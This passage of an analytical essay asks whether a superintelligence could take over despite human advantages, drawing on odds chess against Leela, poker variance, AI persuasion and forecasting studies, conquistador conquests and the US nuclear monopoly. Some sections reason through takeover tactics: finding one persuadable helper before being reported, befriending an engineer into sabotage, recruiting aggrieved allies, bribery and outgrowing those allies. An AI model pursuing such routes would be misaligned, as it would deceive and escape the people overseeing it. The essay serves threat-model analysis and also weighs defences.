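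The chess engine Leela loses to masters when it starts without its queen, unless they have to play quickly. With one minute for the whole game, it won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 against players with Lichess ratings above 3000 at that speed. Kaufman reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that the International Master Levy Rozman beat it 3–2 in games with five minutes plus three seconds per move.

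In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize with a total score of 20–14. A new challenge at two-knight odds opened on 21 March, and Kaufman expected it would again take one of the world's best players to win.

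The table combines these results with Kaufman's estimates to show roughly what handicap makes the contest even. Leela usually wins with a smaller handicap and loses with a larger one.

| Opponent | Fast games (3–5 minutes each) | Slow games (an hour or more each) |
|---|---|---|
| World-class grandmaster (2700 or more) | Queen for knight | Less than a knight |
| Strong grandmaster (2600) | Between queen for knight and a full queen | A knight |
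| International Master (2400) | A queen | A rook |
| Strong club player (2000) | More than a queen | Two knights |

Beginners need a much larger head start. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games by players of all levels, had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess and describes beating Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The analyst suspects that the data exaggerate Leela's strength, but writes that "playing Leela feels like playing chess while tired", because the player keeps blundering.

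An International Master can play Leela evenly in blitz if Leela starts without its queen, and in slow chess if Leela starts without a rook. The extra thinking time is therefore worth about as much to the human as the difference between a queen and a rook, which Kaufman estimates at about four pawns. A superintelligence would also be fast, so the blitz results are relevant, but its advantage would shrink in any contest slow enough for people to think carefully.

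### Training for the handicap

An ordinary engine looks for the best move against an opponent who will find the best reply. When it starts a rook down, every move loses against such an opponent, so the engine does little to favor the move that a human would find hardest to answer. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that Leela's ordinary networks also struggled with missing bishops, which they seemed to "hallucinate ... back into existence".

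Leela's developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume that its opponent is weaker. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that volunteers then retrained the network on knight-odds games between this version and an engine that imitates strong human play. The retrained network achieved the 14–2 result against Lenderman, with two draws. Another engine, Komodo Dragon, had the best earlier record at knight odds and similar speed, with three wins, eight draws and ten losses against grandmasters. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different, but *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* also describes the specially trained networks as much stronger than contempt alone.

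The odds versions avoid exchanging pieces because, as Kaufman explains, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. They also steer towards unfamiliar pawn structures and may give up even more material to keep the position complicated. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in odds chess, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves.

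*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the weakness of this style with rock-paper-scissors. Always playing paper beats someone who always plays rock, but loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. In the discussion of Nakamura's matches, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082 reports drawing five of 14 blitz games at rook odds and losing the rest. In some of the draws, the amateur blocked the position and then moved the king back and forth between two squares. The equivalent of a draw may be enough for people resisting a takeover, because they may need only to keep things as they are.

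### Where more skill stops helping

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses the word "headroom" for the gap between human ability and a task's skill ceiling. Tic-tac-toe has none, since a child can learn to force a draw, but chess has a lot.

In odds chess, a theoretically winning position protects only people who can play it well enough, so the opponent's skill matters as well as the ceiling. Without a rook, Leela would almost certainly lose to a perfect player, however well it played, but it wins because people are far from perfect. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the engine Stockfish, and some players lost with 90–92%.

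The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that there is less room to improve on human performance in pursuing long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma. It concludes that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller for the reasons Barak and Edelman give, but isn't close to zero.

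### Hoel's no-win positions

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses more lopsided games in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. In chess, even an unpractised player could beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns by trading pieces. Hoel thinks great human players would probably win consistently at the strategy game StarCraft if the superintelligence had to start 30 seconds late. Even if it thought a hundred times faster than they do, its side of the game would run at the same speed as theirs.

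Hoel compares conquering the world to a game of StarCraft in which the superintelligence starts with one worker and humanity's bases already cover the map. No strategy could win such a game consistently.

Leela starts losing to every class of player once its handicap is large enough, which supports Hoel's basic point that superior skill can't overcome every disadvantage. But its record counts against Hoel's further claim that small asymmetries often let an ordinary person win. A missing rook is a large asymmetry in chess, yet titled players in Jerusalem won only three of their 17 games at rook odds. StarCraft may be the better comparison, because resources there produce more resources, so an early lead can grow. But Hoel gives no experimental evidence for the 30-second figure.

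The conclusion about world conquest also depends on the starting position. A reader of Hoel's essay replied that humanity might give AI systems control by letting them make more and more of its decisions. Such a system would start the contest with far more than one worker.

### How luck delays an advantage

Chess involves little luck, but a good poker player can lose for months. Suppose a player wins an average of 5 units per 100 hands, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely results vary, is 100 units per 100 hands. After *n* sets of 100 hands, the expected profit is 5*n* and the standard deviation is 100√*n*, so

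expected profit ÷ standard deviation = 0.05 × √*n*

| Hands played | Expected profit | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 84% |
| 160,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 98% |

At 30 hands an hour, 160,000 hands would take more than 5,000 hours. A player with a larger edge, winning 50 units per 100 hands, would need only 1,600 hands for the same 98% chance.

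The player also has to avoid going broke first. With an edge of 5 units, the chance of eventually losing everything is about 37% for a starting stake of 1,000 and about 2% for a stake of 4,000.

The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that AI systems could disempower people just by making slightly better decisions more consistently. This is plausible where there are many small contests and no single loss is fatal, as in much of business. But a takeover attempt may allow few repetitions. If people would shut the system down after one failure, a slight edge would give it little better than an even chance of success, and it would need an overwhelming edge to win reliably.

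But a single attempt can contain many decisions. At queen-for-knight odds, people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, and they could make a mistake on any move. A slow takeover with many chances to correct mistakes would be more like a chess game, while a sudden attack that depended on a few uncertain events would be more like a short session of poker.

### From games to the world

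Leela can't put a missing knight back on the board, but a superintelligence could acquire money, computers or allies during the contest, and could use methods that its opponents hadn't considered. The lack of fixed rules favours the stronger mind, because intelligence helps with finding new options. People also have options that a grandmaster playing Leela doesn't, including switching off the computer.

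The real world also has many players, who could pool their resources against a superintelligence, but it could bribe some of them or turn them against one another. AI systems that stayed on the human side could make a large difference. Kaufman's challenge barred players from using engines, because a person with an extra queen and an ordinary engine would almost certainly win. An AI system somewhat weaker than the superintelligence might likewise help people keep a material advantage that they would lose without it, provided they could trust it.

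Both chess players can see the whole board, whereas people might not know that a takeover attempt had begun. Armies and factories are of little use against an opponent nobody has noticed, so hidden information helps a superintelligence while it prepares. Once it acts, hidden information makes the outcome less certain, because the superintelligence may not know what people are monitoring or which apparent opportunities are traps.

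Leela can lose thousands of games without consequence, but a superintelligence couldn't practise taking over the real world and then start again. This makes a reliable victory harder for it, but people facing their first hostile superintelligence would also lack practice. Xiong, who had a losing score on the first day of the queen-for-knight challenge, said that many earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped.

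## Experiments on persuading people and forecasting events

Unlike Leela in odds chess, which can move only its own pieces, a superintelligence could also try to win over the people opposing it. It would probably have to, because it would need people until machines could do all the physical work. Its success would depend partly on how well it could change people's minds and predict their actions. Researchers have measured both abilities in today's AI systems.

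### How far a conversation moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 AI models. The model tried to persuade each person of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

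Compared with a control group, the conversations moved people 9.4 points on average, and 15.2 points if they had started out disagreeing. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points on average, and would move those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. A shift of 26.5 points could take someone from 30 on the scale, which is clear opposition, to mild support. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36–42% of the original effect.

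*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments in which AI tried to persuade people about the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Three to five rounds of conversation changed voting intentions by much more than political advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they had liked less. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This might have made them more guarded, but they had also agreed to listen, which most voters never do.

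The models in the British experiments persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to give plenty of evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values moved people less than that basic instruction did. Tailoring the argument to the listener's views and background added only about 0.4 points.

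*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) takes the opposite view, calling tailoring "a decisive factor". It cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, given personal information, had a success rate of 64.4% against human persuaders who had none. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information. Hackenburg's team compared AI models with and without personal information, which better tests what tailoring adds.

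The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Across all the models, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o scored only 62% when told to give plenty of evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Making up facts didn't seem to help, since one model was no more persuasive when told to do it. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. A superintelligence might therefore have little need to lie about politics, though it would still have to lie about its own plans.

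### What a larger model adds

Across all the models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. The returns therefore diminish steeply, and at this rate ten more points would take about two million times as much computation.

Other changes took much less computation. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but differed in their later training, and one moved people 3.5 points further than the other. A hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it about as persuasive as the weaker version of GPT-4o.

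These results make it unlikely that just building a bigger model of the same kind would produce an irresistible persuader. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because none of the 19 models was close to being one and it would differ from them in more than size. The scale also limits how large an effect can be measured, since someone who starts at 80 can't move up by more than 20 points.

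### AI against paid persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a related team (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. On political issues, the AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points.

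| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

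The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it keep to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. With these limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

So the AI's advantage came mostly from writing more, and people can't read much more than it already wrote. At 240 words a minute, a person needs over a minute to read a 294-word message, even if the mind that wrote it is a thousand times faster. Such a mind could hold millions of conversations at once, but to do much better in any one of them, it would have to choose its words better. We don't know how much room there is for that. The coached debaters and the slowed AI reached the same level, which could mean that both were near the limit of what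 persuasion can do, or only that current models choose their words about as well as a good debater.

The AI also outperformed human persuaders on a small decision involving real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation per person by about 7p compared with a control conversation, and the AI increased it by 21p.

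Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating made four and a half months after the first.

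AI systems can now clearly out-persuade skilled people in written conversations with strangers. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests, and getting someone to give away a few pence hardly tests that.

### The few people who matter

A system seeking control might need to persuade only one engineer to connect a machine to the internet, or one official to sign a contract, rather than the public. Average effects are a poor guide to such cases, because an average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest did not move. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with a person.

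A system could also search for people who are easy to persuade. Suppose one person in 1,000 would do what it asks. If it approached 5,000 people, it would have a 99% chance of finding at least one helper. But if one person in 100 would report it, the chance of finding a helper before anyone reported it is about 1 in 11, or 9%. The system would do better to sound people out gradually, with requests that seem harmless, or to predict in advance who would agree.

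Long relationships could matter as much as selection. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, some of them daily. If a monthly conversation added ten points each time, and 40% of the accumulated effect survived until the next one, the total would level off at about 17 points. If the conversations were daily and the effect faded at the same rate, the total would exceed 300 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible, so the effects of repeated conversations can't simply add up like this. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated contact among the questions for future research. They also note that people may respond quite differently to someone they already know and trust.

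Ethics rules prevent the most relevant experiments. No university would let researchers test whether an AI system could befriend a power-station engineer over a year and then persuade them to commit sabotage. Some people are open to this kind of persuasion, since it has occasionally worked for confidence tricksters and spies, but they choose their targets carefully and often fail.

The experiments also leave out opposition. Each participant heard from one persuader at a time, but outside an experiment, an engineer can ask a colleague and a voter hears from both parties. If people had trustworthy AI systems of their own, those systems could point out what the persuader was doing.

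### Predicting how children's lives turn out

To pick out the one person in 1,000 who would help, a system would have to predict how individuals behave. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well people can do this in the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each of more than 4,000 American families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

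The usual measure of success is R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everybody and 1 for perfect prediction. The best R² for grades was 0.19, so the typical error was only about 10% smaller than from guessing the average. For all six outcomes, the best entries were only slightly better than a simple model that used four pieces of information that an expert had chosen.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. They used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For almost a third of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a model that used a single piece of information was 0.01.

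A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). These change slowly or follow a regular course, so an earlier measurement is a good predictor of a later one. The child's sex and height at age nine predicted later height nearly as well as the most complicated model did.

### Missing data or chance

These failures have two possible explanations, and they have very different implications for a superintelligence. Either the information was there to collect and the researchers lacked it, or nobody could have known the outcome in advance. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked into this by interviewing 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

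prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between people who look identical in the data, while learning error comes from misjudging the average for such people. Suppose half of a group of identical-looking pupils get a grade of 2 and half get a 4. The best prediction for each pupil is 3, which is always wrong by 1, so the irreducible squared error is 1. A model that predicts 3.5 is wrong by 1.5 for the pupils who get a 2 and by 0.5 for the rest. Its average squared error is 1.25, of which 0.25 is learning error.

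A larger study would reduce learning error, and so might a better reasoner. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts about each child, the number of possible combinations is far greater than the number of people who have ever lived. A model therefore can't learn the average outcome for each combination from examples. It has to rely on general patterns, and a superintelligence might find better ones.

Irreducible error depends on what the researchers measured. One girl, whom Lundberg and colleagues call Lola, got much better grades than the best model had predicted. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, but the study hadn't measured the network of people who helped her. Another girl, Hennessey, did much worse than predicted. She had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two of them physically fought. A superintelligence with access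 to people's messages and phones could have learned about both situations.

A forecast made when Bella was surveyed at age nine could not have drawn on events that hadn't happened yet. She had a happy childhood, but after the survey her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Medical records might have shown that her father had a raised risk of dying, but probably not when he would die.

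Nobody had the missing data, so the Challenge can't show how much of the error each cause explains. But it shows that thousands of survey answers and good statistical methods are not enough to predict a person's life six years ahead. Shorter periods leave less time for unexpected events. A system that kept collecting data would also have learned of the death within days and could have revised its prediction.

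### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasts of public events are easier to compare, because people and AI systems can answer the same questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example, someone who gives a ceasefire an 80% chance of lasting a month scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it lasts and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

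ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with Tetlock's superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101 (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Someone who always gave the more likely outcome a 91% chance, and was right 91% of the time, would score about 0.08; at 89%, they would score about 0.10.

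By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, Cassi's system ranked above them. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to a scale on which guessing scores 50% and perfect forecasts score 100%. Lightning Rod, a company that builds forecasting models, gave the July scores as 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for its own model, which was then in fourth place.

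Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but some of its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from 2024, and most of the superforecasters worked alone, although they do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. AI systems may also rely on market prices. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the prices it had seen.

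The forecasting site Metaculus has professionals and AI systems compete in the same season, which avoids comparing the AI systems with old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the best AI systems against a team of professionals. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
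|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Individually, the professionals still took the top four places. Adding more AI systems didn't help either, as a team of all 274 scored −12.1. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026. De Neufville was working with one of the companies that had entered.

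AI systems have therefore caught up with the best human forecasters within about two years. The tie so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting, but a rapidly improving system would also tie with humans on its way past them. If scores level off near 0.08 over the next few years, that would suggest that most of the remaining error is chance, whereas a continued fall would show that the human level was not a limit.

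### When people react to the forecast

Forecasting people's behaviour may change it, whereas forecasting the weather doesn't change the weather. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If a traffic report predicts a jam on a bridge, drivers may avoid the bridge and prevent the jam.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions to the forecast. Suppose that when a forecaster predicts that a share *f* of drivers will take a bridge, the share who actually take it is 0.8 − 0.6*f*. If the forecast is 80%, only 32% will take the bridge, but a forecast of 50% will come true. The economist Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that an accurate published election forecast is possible in principle if voters respond to it without sudden jumps. Finding that forecast, though, requires knowing how people will respond.

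A superintelligence could keep its forecasts secret, but it would have to act on them, and people could react to its actions. If it bought up chips because it expected a shortage, other buyers would notice the rising price and might start hoarding too.

Opponents can also make themselves hard to predict on purpose. If a guard can watch only one of four doors each night and chooses it at random, an intruder who knows everything about the guard's habits will still run into the guard one time in four. A plan that requires getting in on five different nights has only a 24% chance of succeeding, however intelligent the intruder is. People are bad at being random when they rely on their own judgement, but they can easily use dice instead.

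Randomness protects only against the options the defender has thought of. A cleverer intruder might find a window, bribe the guard or watch the dice. It might also redesign its plan so that it needs to get in only once, which would raise its chance of success to 75%. Random inspections still make success less certain, even for an opponent that finds most of the defender's mistakes.

### Influence in place of foresight

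An agent that can influence events doesn't need to predict them as accurately. Charles, a boy in the Fragile Families study, did his online schooling in the basement for a term and often played video games there instead. His grades fell far below the best model's prediction. His mother hadn't foreseen this either, but when she saw the results she said "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered. She got the outcome she wanted by noticing a problem and correcting it, much as feedback can control a chaotic system.

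A superintelligence could do something similar with adults. If two officials were competing for a promotion, it could offer help to both, so it would not need to predict which one would win. If it needed a company to stay in business, it could place orders with that company. It could also influence a large group without knowing what any one person would do, just as someone can shift an election by two percentage points without knowing which voters will change their minds.

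This is a strong reply to anyone who argues from the Fragile Families Challenge that people are too unpredictable to steer. But to influence people, an agent still has to predict what its own actions will cause. An offer of help, for example, might win over an official or make the official suspicious. Forecasters call a prediction of what will follow if something happens a conditional forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI systems equal to top human forecasters on traditional questions but lists conditional ones among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because the agent takes only one of the possible actions and nobody sees what the others would have caused.

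## Historical cases of small groups gaining control

Small groups have sometimes taken control of societies thousands of times their size. Unlike players in odds chess, these groups could recruit allies, break promises and use whatever they captured.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued from such cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 AI Impacts post on the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said the post was a reply to an overly simple model of military takeover. If the side with more people and wealth always won, all three conquests should have failed.

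### Three conquests

The table is based mainly on Kokotajlo's figures.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The Aztec empire, with several million people | The Inca empire, which was larger | Ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean |
| Force | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons at the start | 168 soldiers at the start | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers |
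| Technology | Steel armour, horses and gunpowder, all new to the Aztecs | The same, all new to the Incas | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannons |
| Time taken | About two years (1519–21) | Captured the emperor in 1532, but Spain needed 40 years to secure the region | About seven years (1506–13) |
| Local conditions | Other cities resented Aztec rule, and smallpox arrived in 1520 | A civil war and an epidemic | Local conflicts, but no epidemic or civil war that helped him |

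Cortés came close to failing. His expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed in Mexico to arrest him. He defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. Soon afterwards, an uprising drove him out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with heavy losses. Afonso's success was incomplete. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had carried out his plan by 1513, but in that year he failed to take Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea.

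Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of these victories. Armoured men could still die, gunpowder was scarce, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo attributes the rest to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing African ports. The Aztecs and Incas had never faced such invaders. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico.

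That seems right, but local warriors would have lacked ships, reinforcements and a distant king to represent. Kokotajlo concedes that Cortés and Pizarro's claim to represent a large state may have been crucial to getting their first audiences. Much of the evidence for their cunning also comes from the Spanish. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, that Spanish writers recast the conquest as a just war. Cortés had disobeyed his superiors, so he had good reason to make his decisions look brilliant.

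### Disease, allies and civil war

Matthew Barnett, who made the argument for trade over takeover, replied to Kokotajlo that disease was the main reason for the European conquests in the Americas, drawing on books by Jared Diamond, Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor in about 1526 and then his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons fought the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

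Kokotajlo answered that 500 men conquering five million people would be outnumbered 10,000 to one, and still 1,000 to one if disease first killed 90% of those people. Barnett replied that a society loses far more than 90% of its strength when it loses 90% of its people, because its chain of command collapses.

The timing in Mexico supports Kokotajlo, because Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and found allies before smallpox struck the capital. In Peru, disease mattered from the start because it set off the civil war. Disease also helped Spain keep both regions, since epidemics kept killing people for decades. Kokotajlo at first accepted a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

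Cortés's indigenous allies are a more serious problem for the claim that a small group defeated the Aztecs. At the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, so at most about one attacker in 80 was Spanish. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two armies may have been about the same size. Many of Cortés's allies came from Tlaxcala, a rival state with its own reasons to want the Aztecs defeated.

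These facts weaken the case that skill alone can overcome odds of thousands to one. But they strengthen the parallel with AI, because an AI system could also look for people with grievances and offer to help them. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers. Today's rival states, companies and political parties would give an AI many opportunities to offer such help. Each might believe, as the Tlaxcalans probably did, that it was using its new ally for its own ends.

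The newcomer also has to end up more powerful than its allies once the common enemy is gone. The Spaniards managed this partly because more of them kept arriving while epidemics killed their allies as well as their enemies. An AI system would need to gain strength faster than its allies, for example by running more copies of itself or building robots.

Cortés was helped by a smallpox epidemic he didn't plan, and Pizarro by an Inca civil war he didn't start. Their victories show what an attacker can do with good luck, but not that it can win whenever it chooses. A superintelligence might wait for a similar crisis or try to cause one. Barnett suggests that the main lesson may be about AI systems creating pandemics, which would be a different route to control than superior strategy.

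### The American nuclear monopoly

The main historical case against the claim is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The United States also had the world's largest economy, but it didn't gain control of the world or even deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

One reason was that the United States had very few bombs. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports an estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400, and says the armed forces lacked the teams to assemble even the few they had. The stockpile grew slowly, according to figures the U.S. Department of Energy (1993) released after the Cold War.

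| Year | Bombs in the American stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1951 | 438 |

The US nuclear stockpile passed 400 bombs only after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The government kept the shortage secret. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs or 500.

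Delivering the bombs was also difficult. The B-29 bomber couldn't reach most Soviet cities from the United States and return, so it needed bases abroad. The B-29s that the United States sent to Britain during the Berlin blockade weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare describes a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, in which none of 150 crews completed the mission as directed.

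Even a perfectly executed attack might not have forced the Soviet Union to surrender. In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). Assuming that every planned bomb would reach its target, they estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but that it "would not, per se, bring about capitulation". They predicted that it would make most Soviet people more willing to fight and wouldn't seriously reduce the army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, broadly agreed but considered the psychological predictions very uncertain.

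Political restraint mattered too, but it is hard to separate from these practical limits before 1949, so the years that followed are a better test. Pimpale notes that the United States remained the only country with practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them until about the mid-1950s. It had 841 bombs by 1952 but didn't launch the preventive war that some of its officers wanted. By 1962 it had 25,540 warheads, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), but the Soviet Union could then retaliate.

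The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than expected. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that American experts hadn't expected a Soviet bomb before 1952. Spies had helped the Soviet programme. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, some senior officials doubted that the monopoly was over even after aircraft collected radioactive traces of the Soviet test. The institute expects a rival's superintelligence to be harder to detect because a superintelligence would leave no such traces.

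The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 shows that a large technological lead can end before its owner has built enough of the new technology to exploit the lead. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do with such a lead. Even with enough bombs to destroy Soviet cities, the United States would have needed soldiers and officials to control the country. A superintelligence might be able to do much of that work itself, although it would probably begin with far fewer resources than the United States had in 1945.

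### Wars between unequal powers

A handful of famous cases can't show how often the weaker side wins. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, therefore examined wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger. He measured a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. Because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, he halved their figure, and he included a war if

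(strong side's population × forces ÷ 2) ÷ (weak side's population × forces) ≥ 5

A country with a little over three times as many people and soldiers as its opponent meets this test. The two sides in many of these wars were therefore much closer in size than Cortés's force and its opponents were when he landed.

Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars* reports that the stronger side won 71.5% of 200 wars between unequal opponents, but that its share of victories fell steadily over time.

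| Period | Wars | Share won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The overall figure also includes the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, and the percentages add up only if both count as victories for the stronger side. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, so a war's result can depend on when it is judged. By contrast, the 2001 article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side.

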